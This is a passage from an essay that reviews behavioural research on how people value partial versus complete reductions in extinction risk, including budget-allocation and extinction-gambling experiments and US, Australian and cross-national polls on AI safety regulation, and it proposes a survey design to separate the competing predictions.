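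Economists also disagree about what the classic gambling experiments show. In those experiments, people prefer a sure prize to a gamble that might pay nothing, but their preference reverses when both options might pay nothing. This may show that people value certainty, or just that they dislike the possibility of leaving with nothing. The dispute matters less for protection against losses because those gambles involve prizes.

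### Zero of what?

The same measure can be described as removing one risk completely or as partly reducing a broader one. For example, insurance that covers fire but not flood gives full protection against fire, or partial protection against property loss. In an experiment first published in 1982 and described in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether such descriptions matter.

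Half of a group of college students read about a disease that would strike 20% of the population and a vaccine that protected half of the people who took it. The other half read that the disease had two strains, each striking 10% of the population, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. Both vaccines lower a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of the students who read about the two strains said they would get vaccinated, compared with 40% of the others.

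Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives a similar result if people consider only the strain that the vaccine stops. Removing a 10% risk gets a weight of 0.17, while lowering a 20% risk to 10% gets 0.09. The students only said what they would do, and each saw only one description. If they had seen both together, many might have noticed that the vaccines were equally good.

*100% of anything looks good* (Li and Chapman, 2009) reports that 470 people preferred a vaccine that was 100% effective against the infections behind 70% of cancer cases to one that was 70% effective against the infections behind all of them. In a second experiment, 129 people also found a vaccine more attractive if it covered 100% of its possible targets, even though it didn't always work. The appeal of 100% therefore isn't limited to probabilities, and Li notes that "almost anything can be described as 100% of something".

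None of these experiments concerned extinction, but the same effect could easily occur there, depending on how the risk is described. A policy could be presented as completely removing the risk from a particular cause, such as asteroids, but the total risk can't reach zero while any cause remains, including causes nobody has thought of.

Removing the asteroid risk would hardly change the total extinction risk. According to the figures Chevalier used, an asteroid that could end civilization has about a 1-in-7,000 chance of hitting the Earth each century. If every such impact caused extinction and the total risk were 5% per century, removing the whole asteroid risk would lower the total to 4.986%. The real change would be even smaller, because astronomers have already ruled out most of the danger from large asteroids. Lowering the total from 5% to 4.95% sounds like almost nothing, but it would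 remove at least three and a half times as much risk as eliminating the asteroid risk.

As a rough illustration, Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives the removal of a 1 in 7,000 risk a weight of about 0.0022 if people consider asteroids alone, but only about 0.0002 if they consider the same change as a small cut in a total risk of 5%. The probabilities are too small for either number to be reliable, but the first is about 11 times the second. A poll would therefore probably find more support for a programme to "eliminate the risk from asteroids" than for one to lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.986%.

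## How well do people divide money among extinction risks?

A government that wants to prevent extinction has to decide how much to spend on each threat, because no budget can remove them all. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide the money and tested how close 2,072 Americans came to it. Participants saw three risks side by side, which psychologists call joint evaluation, and read how much money would lower each one. Many of the surveys where payments hardly rose with the size of the cut in risk used separate evaluation, in which people judge one option alone.

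### Multiplying the chances of survival

Humanity has to survive every threat to avoid extinction. If the threats are independent, meaning one doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. With an 80% chance of surviving one threat and a 50% chance of surviving another, the chance of surviving both is 40%.

This makes some small improvements worth more than large ones. In Elga and colleagues' example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%. The second improvement is eight times as large in percentage points, but it helps only if humanity also survives the first catastrophe, and the chance of that is still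 4%.

The researchers describe each risk with two numbers. Baseline survival, *s*, is the chance of surviving the risk if nobody spends anything more on it. Addressability, *a*, is how much that chance rises if the risk gets the whole budget. If *v* is the share of the budget that a risk gets, the chance of surviving three risks is

*S* = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃)

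This assumes that every dollar spent on a risk does as much good as the one before, and that spending the whole budget on one risk wouldn't eliminate it.

The best division depends on the ratio *c* = *s*/*a*, which the researchers call "complacency". The ratio is low when humanity is unlikely to survive a risk or when money reduces the risk a lot. The first dollars should go to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on it raises its chance of survival, and therefore its ratio. Once that ratio has risen to the level of the next lowest, the two risks should share the money so that their ratios rise together, and so on until the budget runs out. If *k* risks get money and *c̄* is the average of their starting ratios, the share for each is

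*v* = 1/*k* + (*c̄* − *c*)

Each funded risk therefore gets an equal share, plus or minus the gap between its ratio and the average. The funded risks are the *k* with the lowest ratios, where *k* is the largest number for which every share is above zero.

The table applies the rule to three invented risks and a budget of $100 million.

| Risk | Baseline survival | Gain from the whole budget | Ratio | Best amount |
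|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 points | 0.5 | $62.5 million |
| B | 30% | 40 points | 0.75 | $37.5 million |
| C | 60% | 30 points | 2 | $0 |

Money lowers risk B twice as fast as risk A, but risk A still gets more of it because humanity is so unlikely to survive that risk. This division raises the chance of surviving all three risks from 1.8% to 6.1%. Equal shares would raise it to 5.1%, and spending everything on B to 4.2%.

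### What people did with $100 million

For the first experiment, in November 2023, the researchers recruited 1,199 Americans through Prolific and kept the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Each participant played the director of an organization that works to reduce existential risk, and divided a hypothetical $100 million to minimize the chance that any of three disasters would happen. They were told how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would lower that probability. Each participant solved six problems from a set of 120 and explained their answers in writing. Everyone was paid a flat $3, regardless of how well they divided the money.

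People divided the money too evenly. The paper measures evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same. Entropy averaged 0.83 for the best answers and 1.03 for the participants' answers. Some of this evenness may come from averaging the answers of the about 39 people who worked on each problem. If half of them had given everything to one risk and half to another, the average would be an even split between those two risks, even though nobody chose that.

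To find out which numbers people relied on, Elga and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each risk a score:

score = −*β*ₛ × (*s* / sum of all *s*) + *β*ₐ × (*a* / sum of all *a*)

A risk with a higher score gets a larger share of the money. The weight *β*ₛ measures how strongly people favour risks that humanity is unlikely to survive, and *β*ₐ measures how strongly they favour risks that money can reduce. For comparison, the researchers fitted the same formula to the best answers.

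| Answers | Weight on baseline survival | Weight on addressability |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.63 | 2.98 |
| First experiment | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| Reworded in terms of survival | 0.34 | 2.94 |
| Reworded, with multiplying factors | 0.40 | 3.31 |

In the first experiment, people gave addressability about four fifths of the weight it deserved, and baseline survival only about a quarter. They underfunded the risks with the lowest chances of survival the most, and mostly gave too much money to the others.

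For the three invented risks above, the fitted formula predicts that people would give about $31 million to A, $44 million to B and $25 million to C. This split would raise the chance of survival to 5.2%, which is about four fifths of the largest possible improvement but hardly better than equal shares would achieve.

Misunderstanding the goal doesn't seem to explain how people divided the money. If they had been trying to maximize the sum of the survival chances, they should have given everything to the risk with the highest addressability, and they didn't.

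### Would clearer wording help?

A second experiment, in January 2024, tested two other wordings on new participants. The first gave the chance of avoiding each disaster with and without the whole budget. The second also gave the number by which the budget would multiply that chance, such as three if it raised survival from 10% to 30%. A larger multiplier always means a lower ratio of baseline survival to addressability, so with the second wording participants no longer had to work out which risk deserved money first.

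After exclusions, 797 people remained in the first group and 492 in the second. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, because 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

Elga and colleagues conclude that the wording made little difference. People's average allocations in the new versions correlated highly with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90). The paper also cites a comparison of average allocations, but this could not have found a difference, because the three shares always add up to 100% and so always average a third. Other results suggest that the new wordings made the answers worse. The weight on baseline survival fell by more than half, and the correlation between people's allocations and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

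The researchers suggest, but didn't test, letting decision-makers choose between complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that nobody has to multiply anything.

### Seeing the cuts side by side

People respond strongly to addressability, which qualifies the finding that they are insensitive to the size of a cut in risk. It is easy to see that 40 points is more than 20 when the numbers are next to each other. The Polish respondents who compared heart drugs side by side also responded fairly well to how many deaths each drug prevented. Someone who reads about only one programme, which lowers a risk by two points, may not know whether that is a lot because they have nothing to compare it with.

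The task also gave participants little to consider besides the numbers. The disasters were abstract, so nobody could favour the one they dreaded most or had just seen in the news. If the three risks had been nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, people might have relied less on the numbers. The budget was also fixed, and the money wasn't theirs. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the size of a reduction in risk to choose between programmes, but it doesn't show that they would pay more tax for a larger reduction. A researcher could test that by asking everyone what each of the same two programmes is worth, showing them together to some people and one at a time to others.

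### When every risk is small

The disasters in the experiment were far more likely than most people think extinction is. In the paper's example, the three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of avoiding all of them is less than 0.1%. The researchers drew baseline survival and addressability at random between 1% and 99%, with the two adding up to less than 100%, which gives an average baseline survival of about 34%. The median American in Coleman's surveys put the chance of avoiding extinction from any cause over the next century at 95%.

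A reader raised this objection when the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Elga agreed that baseline survival matters much less when risks are small. Suppose humanity has a chance *s*₁ of surviving one risk and a higher chance *s*₂ of surviving another. Raising *s*₁ by a small amount *x* adds *x* × *s*₂ to the chance of surviving both, while raising *s*₂ by the same amount adds *x* × *s*₁. The first improvement is therefore worth *s*₂/*s*₁ times as much as the second.

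| Chances of surviving the two risks | Extra value of improving the lower one |
|---|---|
| 4% and 40% | 900% |
| 80% and 99% | 24% |
| 90% and 99% | 10% |
| 97% and 99% | 2% |

For risks of a few percent, people lose almost nothing by ignoring baseline survival and adding up the percentage points of risk that each project removes.

Dividing the money too evenly is still a mistake under the model's assumptions. Suppose the whole budget could lower a 5% risk by two percentage points or a 2% risk by one. The ratios of the chance of surviving each risk to the possible reduction are 47.5 and 98. The second risk should get money only if the ratios differ by less than 1, so the first should get everything. That raises the chance of surviving both from 93.1% to 95.1%. An even split raises it to 94.6%, achieving only about three quarters of the possible gain.

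This conclusion assumes that the last dollar spent on a risk does as much good as the first, which Elga and colleagues admit is usually unrealistic. If returns diminish for every risk, as they have in the search for large asteroids, a sensible government will spread its money across them. So people who divide a real budget fairly evenly may be right, or at least following a habit that usually serves them well.

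### Neglecting the worst risk, or favouring it?

*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nearly the opposite bias in nine studies with 3,653 participants, most of whom played for small real bonuses. To win, a player had to meet two independent requirements, one less likely to be met than the other. This problem has the same structure as surviving two catastrophes.

In the first study, 252 Americans played a game that they could win only by meeting two requirements, and they could raise the chance of meeting one of them by repeatedly typing "ab" on a keyboard. A player might start with chances of 20% and 40%, and so an 8% chance of winning. Raising the 20% to 25% or the 40% to 50% would increase the chance of winning to 10%. Both improvements took the same effort, but people accepted the work 59% of the time for the less likely requirement and 49% of the time for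 the more likely one. In the second study, people still favoured the less likely requirement when improving the other would have given them a better chance of winning.

The third study comes closest to testing Elga's proposed remedy, because players were told how much each improvement would raise their overall chance of winning. The gap shrank to about five percentage points, which suggests that showing the total effect helps, although this study had different participants, some of them British.

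People showed the bias whether they considered one improvement at a time or chose between two. In the fourth study, 64% of those who chose between two improvements picked the one for the less likely requirement, but only 50% picked the equivalent option when the choice was between two separate lotteries. Lewis and colleagues think people trying to fix a problem look for the biggest obstacle and then judge every option by its effect on that obstacle.

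Lewis's results are hard to reconcile with Elga's. Suppose people have a 20% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Spending the whole budget on the first would raise its survival chance to 35%, while spending it all on the second would raise that one to 70%. The best division is half each. Elga's formula, which was fitted to problems with three risks, predicts that people would give only about 38% to the risk they are less likely to survive. Lewis's results suggest that people would favour that risk.

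Attention may explain part of the difference. Lewis and colleagues excluded many people for rushing or failing comprehension questions. In several studies, the excluded people leaned slightly towards the more likely requirement, possibly because they just picked the larger number of percentage points. Elga's participants had also passed a check, but they had no money at stake. The task format may matter as well. Someone dividing $100 million can give every risk something, which leaves too little for a risk that needs most of the budget. Lewis's players had to accept or reject an improvement, or choose between two.

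When all the risks are small, the worst-first habit could be more harmful than neglecting baseline survival. A government should then fund whatever removes the most risk per dollar, and should give the largest risk almost no extra priority for its size. Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers with this habit may spend too little on threats that seem less severe but are easier to reduce.

### Playing for survival

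In these experiments people made one-off decisions, but humanity has to survive year after year. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) studied repeated decisions using a game with real money. In each of 100 rounds, the 157 participants chose between a safe lottery with a 50% chance of 1p and a risky one with a 47.5% chance of 10p and a 5% chance of "extinction". Extinction stopped a player from earning any more, and in one of the two versions of the game the player also lost the money already won.

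A player who can keep past winnings should play safe for 56 rounds and then take the risky lottery every time, because an early extinction forfeits more future rounds. About 10% of players would survive this strategy, but 23% of participants survived, so they took fewer risks than they should have. They also took risks too early, with those still in the game choosing the risky lottery about 47% of the time by round 50.

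A player who can lose everything should start with a few risks and then become cautious. At the start, 100 safe choices are worth about 50p, so a 5% chance of extinction costs about 2.5p. The risky lottery pays about 4.25p more than the safe one on average, so it is worth choosing until the player has more than about 85p to lose. Participants came close to this strategy without a computer to calculate it. 57% of them survived, compared with 67% under the best strategy, a difference that could be due to chance.

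*Decision making under extinction risk* reports three further experiments with the task, including one type of event short of extinction. People again chose fairly good overall strategies, but some chased their losses, some didn't respond enough to how much was at stake, and some overlooked the future earnings that extinction would cost them. The last mistake resembles the neglect of the long run that Schubert's team suspected, though here the lost future is only a few minutes of small payments.

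The 2026 version, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, lets players buy protection. Each round's chance of extinction starts at 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and every £0.02 a player invests halves it. Players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones. They also did not adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

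By a rough calculation, players should have halved a 10% risk three times and then stopped. Suppose a player has £2 to lose, in past and expected future winnings. The first halving saves 10p on average, the second 5p and the third 2.5p. A fourth would save only 1.25p, less than its price of 2p.

| Risk in the round | Halvings worth buying | Cost | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 | 2p | 1.25% |
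| 5% | 2 | 4p | 1.25% |
| 10% | 3 | 6p | 1.25% |

The player should therefore spend more when the risk is higher, bringing every risk down to the same level. Participants spent too much on the smallest risk and too little on the largest, as someone who paid 4p in every round would. This fits probability insensitivity well, but players who varied their payments too little would produce the same pattern. Participants could compare the three risks over 100 rounds, whereas people who value a single programme often have nothing to compare it with.

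### What losing a bonus can show about losing humanity

If people spend too little on a 10% risk in a simple game with exact numbers and real money, they will probably not do better when experts disagree about the probability.

But the stakes were tiny. In the version where Maier's players could lose everything, they usually had less than about £1 at risk. After "extinction", they saw a mushroom cloud and clicked through the remaining rounds. People might be much more careful with their children's lives than with 80p. They might also be so horrified by extinction that they ignore the probabilities, which a game with such small stakes would not show. The games are therefore only weak evidence of how fear or moral conviction would change people's responses to a cut in risk.

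The solo games also leave out the temptation to let others pay. A planned study, *Stage 1 Registered Report*, will compare an individual extinction game with one in which a group shares the danger and each member decides whether to contribute. The comparison is meant to show whether people take too much risk because they misunderstand it or because they fail to cooperate. The study will also test two remedies, teaching players the best strategy and letting the group vote on what to do.

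## What does this predict for support of AI safety measures that only lower the risk?

Safety tests, independent audits and security rules are partial measures, meaning that they could make an AI catastrophe less likely but can't make it impossible. The studies of air bags, insecticides and vaccines give conflicting predictions about how the public will react to such measures.

### Three measures and what they are worth

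Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a government could adopt one of three measures, which would lower it to 9%, 5%, or zero. Suppose also that a voter would pay at most $100 a year to remove the risk completely. How much she would pay for the partial measures depends on how she values a cut in risk.

| How the voter values a cut | To 9% | To 5% | To zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
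| In proportion to its size | $10 | $50 | $100 | 1 : 5 : 10 |
| The same whatever its size | $100 | $100 | $100 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| As in the telephone surveys about air bags | $50 | $81 | $100 | 1 : 1.6 : 2 |
| By Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula | $6 | $35 | $100 | 1 : 5.6 : 16 |

The air-bag row is based on the assumption that each doubling of the risk reduction raises payments by 23%. The weighting formula gives a 10% risk a weight of 0.170, a 9% risk 0.160 and a 5% risk 0.111, so cutting the risk from 5% to zero is worth almost twice as much as cutting it from 10% to 5%.

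Suppose the measures cost the voter $8 for each percentage point of risk they remove, so their prices are $8, $40 and $80. If she values cuts in proportion to their size, each measure is worth its price, and removing the risk completely is the best choice. If she would pay $100 for any cut at all, she should choose the cheapest measure, even though it leaves 90% of the risk. If she follows the weighting formula, she will reject both partial measures and pay for complete removal.

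Insensitivity to the size of a cut therefore helps weak measures, especially when people judge each one alone. The certainty effect hurts partial measures, probably most when people see them beside one that is said to eliminate the risk. The weighting formula doesn't include the other options, but the insecticide shoppers had already priced a completely safe product when they offered so little for a partly safe one. Comparing measures side by side also makes it easier to see which cut is larger, and this further hurts weak measures.

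A vote for a measure shows only that the voter values it more than it costs her, so high support for a weak measure doesn't prove that people are insensitive to the size of the risk reduction. At the official value of a life that Jones used, cutting her own risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner acting for humanity would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk. Anyone who valued safety that highly would vote for all three measures at the prices above, even if she valued each cut in proportion to its size. Polls can distinguish between the theories only if the measures are expensive enough for some people to refuse the weaker ones.

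### Standards, bans and no rules at all

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. In the main questions, it asked them to choose between two approaches. The table gives the results from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), leaving out voters who weren't sure.

| Approach with safeguards | Alternative | Chose safeguards | Chose the alternative |
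|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | Local data centres with no AI rules | 73% | 6% |
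| Local data centres with AI guardrails | No new local data centres | 47% | 38% |

Voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative the institute offered. This looks like evidence against a strong certainty effect, because a ban on more powerful AI comes closest to guaranteeing that no new danger will arise, and voters preferred standards to the ban by 45 points. When they were asked to choose between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. At least 42% of voters therefore prefer a ban to no regulation but don't prefer it to standards.

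However, none of the options said how much it would lower any risk. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording, in which the standards would require companies to build in guardrails that keep AI under human control and stop people from making bioweapons with it. Voters could easily have read this as a promise of complete protection. The ban would apply only "for the time being" and would delay whatever benefits more powerful AI might bring. So a voter who cared only about reaching zero risk could have chosen either option, and the poll doesn't show how many people would choose the standards if they knew that half the danger would remain.

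The contest over data centres was closer, and Democrats split 44% to 44%. A local ban guarantees that no new data centre will open nearby, so the certainty effect may have made the ban more attractive. But some voters may not want a data centre near their homes, whatever rules apply to the AI inside it.

The questions about standards, a ban and no regulation described each option without listing drawbacks, although the institute writes that its central questions included the counterargument to regulation. When the survey included objections, such as slower innovation and too much government influence, support for testing and review was somewhat lower, ranging from 59% for government tests focused on national security to 71% for a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release.

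People were simply asked whether they agreed with three further statements, which also mentioned no drawbacks. Support was even higher: 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control is addressed, and 82% that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The three results are too close together to show that the word "guaranteed" appealed to people who want certainty.

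An earlier poll by the same institute offered four approaches, from a pause on AI to letting companies develop it freely. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% chose mandatory standards, under which a government board would have to certify new models before release. Standards also won in June 2026, when voters had only two options, so people's tendency to pick a middle option as a sensible compromise can't fully explain the result.

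### Do stronger measures get more support?

If people judge each measure on its own and pay little attention to how much it achieves, weak measures should be about as popular as strong ones, or more popular if they seem to have fewer downsides. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, fits this prediction. Making companies publish the results of safety tests and requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment each had 89% support. Only 80% supported giving the federal government the authority to block a risky system, which is a stronger measure than publishing test results because a bad result doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing the system.

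The nine-point gap could have other causes. Some people may fear that officials would abuse the power to block products, and some may think publicity would restrain companies enough. Still, the measure that could directly keep a dangerous system off the market was the least popular of the three, so popularity is a poor guide to how much safety a measure provides.

People seem to notice how strong a measure is when they see two versions of it together. In the June 2026 survey, people preferred required review to voluntary review by 43 points. This agrees with the experiments on side-by-side comparison, although the survey described the versions only in words. A company that offers voluntary testing may therefore win approval as long as nobody proposes a mandatory version.

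The closest measure of support for a stated cut in AI risk is a survey of 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay. A measure that leaves some risk can therefore be very popular, even when it means giving up considerable progress.

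This result doesn't show which theory is right, because the cut in risk is so large. The cut is worth 90% as much as removing the risk entirely if people value cuts proportionally, and 78% as much under the weighting formula, so neither theory predicts that people would reject it. Noetel gives results for only this cut. If nearly as many people would accept a ten-year delay to lower the risk from 5% to 4%, that would be strong evidence that people are insensitive to the size of the cut.

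Another answer in the same survey suggests that many people do want zero risk. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. A 1% risk of death takes about five months, on average, from someone with 40 years left to live, so people who counted only their own years should have accepted. Those who refused may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or thought it wrong to risk everyone's life.

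At least 30% of the sample must have both supported the delay, which leaves a 0.5% risk, and refused the 1% risk. The two answers are compatible if people judge a risk by whether it is going up or down. Similarly, the insecticide shoppers paid something for partial cuts in risk but mostly refused a slightly riskier product. People may therefore support a partial measure more when they see it as lowering a risk they already face than when they see it as permission to build something that might kill them.

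### Safety against speed

Several polls have tested whether people support AI safety even when it has a downside, usually slower progress. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. The question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried mainly about stolen data would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

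In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when warned that America might lose its lead in AI to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found a similar pattern among 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress. People therefore seem to accept that safety measures have drawbacks and still want them.

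Lundgren and Tallberg ran a better-controlled test in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

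*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that safety raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points compared with innovation, about four times the effect of who was in charge or whether the rules were national. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. The 12-point gap isn't directly comparable with the 78% to 8% result in the American poll, because people were weighing three features at once. But it suggests that safety is one consideration among several, and that lopsided polls can exaggerate how decisive it is.

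People who saw AI as riskier also had a stronger preference for safety, which makes sense if they expect safety measures to prevent more harm. But this doesn't show whether support depends on how much a measure reduces the risk. Each proposal in the experiment either put safety first or didn't, so Lundgren and Tallberg can't say whether one that removed half the risk would get more support than one that removed a tenth.

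### Jobs and children before extinction

All these polls measure approval, which is easy to give. Trippenbach and his co-authors wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

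*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, while messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and it ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well.

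This method forces people to distinguish between messages they might otherwise all rate as important. But one theme has to come last, so the result doesn't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. Wording can also matter a good deal, because each theme had only three messages. For example, a single unpopular message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to build public pressure for AI regulation and say that fears of mortal danger first moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see extinction do badly in their study. But the result does support the strategy their paper recommends. They suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these mechanisms for AI.

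The first explanation fits their results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, and focus group participants associated the children theme with teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Both themes still did better than the extinction theme. A lack of personal connection seems more plausible, especially since most Americans expect AI to take away jobs, according to CBS News (2026).

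Even people who believe in the danger rarely make it a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, so roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI will cause extinction seems almost unrelated to prioritizing the issue, much as in the 2018 survey about extinction in general.

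A measure that would only lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% will therefore probably have few active supporters, even if most people approve of it. Telling people that it lowers the chance to 5% may not help much, even if they understand the difference. Someone who supports safety tests because she is worried about her children might support them regardless of how much they reduce the risk of extinction. Her survey answers would then look the same as those of someone who can't tell a small reduction from a large one.

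Some measures can gain support for other reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection could begin as a response to everyday harms and later help prevent catastrophes. Research on how to keep control of AI smarter than humans has fewer everyday benefits. They admit that the strategy can fail if politicians respond with something like age limits for chatbots and public concern then fades.

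### Who regulates, who pays and whether it works

There is only weak evidence that people support AI safety measures simply because they trust regulators, without judging the risk themselves. Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government made no significant difference to support for regulating AI. In America, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. Yet Democrats in the June 2026 survey were slightly more likely to choose mandatory standards over no regulation (82%, against 77% of Republicans).

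Distrust of companies is a more likely explanation. Most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI, according to Gallup (2026), and only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. People who think this way may want binding rules to restrain powerful firms, whether or not the rules make a catastrophe less likely. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, so this explanation is far from certain.

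Cost and fairness probably matter more than the polls show. Under mandatory standards, AI companies pay for the tests and safeguards, and voters may think it fair that whoever creates a danger should pay to control it. Voters themselves would pay for a tax-funded programme, such as the spending of 5% of GDP implied by Jones's first calculation. In the surveys about pandemics and space debris, between 10% and 18% of people refused to pay as a protest. A tax for AI safety could therefore be much less popular than a regulation that lowers the risk by the same amount.

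Party makes little difference to support for basic safety measures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Party matters more when a measure requires international cooperation. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats preferred that the US coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act independently. A treaty could therefore lose Republican support even if it lowered the risk more than any domestic law.

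Age may matter more than party. In the June 2026 survey, 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. But young Americans are becoming more critical of AI. Gallup found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought it did more harm than good in 2026, up from 36% a year earlier.

Finally, people may doubt that a measure would work. If they read that a law will cut the risk from 10% to zero, they will probably expect a smaller reduction, and if they read about "guardrails", they have to guess the effect. Doubt should lower support for every measure, but most of all for those said to eliminate the risk, because complete safety is the hardest claim to believe. This would hide the certainty effect. The AI Policy Institute did not ask voters how much they thought its standards or its ban would lower the risk, so the large majority for standards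 may include people who thought standards were safer than a ban.

### An experiment that could separate the predictions

No known study randomly varies how much a measure lowers the risk from AI, or asks people what they would pay for the reduction. Researchers could run such a study without much difficulty. They could tell each participant about one programme that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe this century from 10% to 9%, 5%, 1% or zero, and ask whether they would vote for it if it came with a yearly tax, drawn at random from, say, $10 to $1,000. The votes at different tax levels would show what the typical participant would pay for each reduction in risk.

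The ratio of the payment for the cut to 5% to the payment for the cut to 9% would show whether people are insensitive to the size of the cut. It should be about 5 if people value cuts proportionally or follow the weighting formula, about 1.6 if they behave like the air-bag respondents, and 1 if size makes no difference. The cut to 1% would test the certainty effect. It should be worth 90% as much as complete removal if people value cuts proportionally, but only 77% as much if they follow the weighting formula. Because these predictions are fairly close, the researchers would need a large sample to tell them apart.

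Another group should see all four programmes together. If the certainty effect depends on comparison, support for the cut to 5% should be lower when people see it beside the programme that removes the risk than when they see it on its own. The researchers should keep the tax for the cut to 5% the same in both conditions, since a cheaper alternative could also reduce support for it.

The study would also have to control for other reasons people want AI regulation. All participants should read that the programme would not affect jobs, children or privacy, and that the same agency would run it however much it reduced the risk. Afterwards they should say how likely they thought a catastrophe was without the programme and how much they expected the programme to help. Many will not accept the starting figure of 10%. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, two thirds of American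 adults put the chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" at 61% or more if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

With 1,000 people for each of the four programmes, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in support at the same average tax. The part in which people judge one programme alone would therefore need 4,000 participants, less than a third of the number in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.
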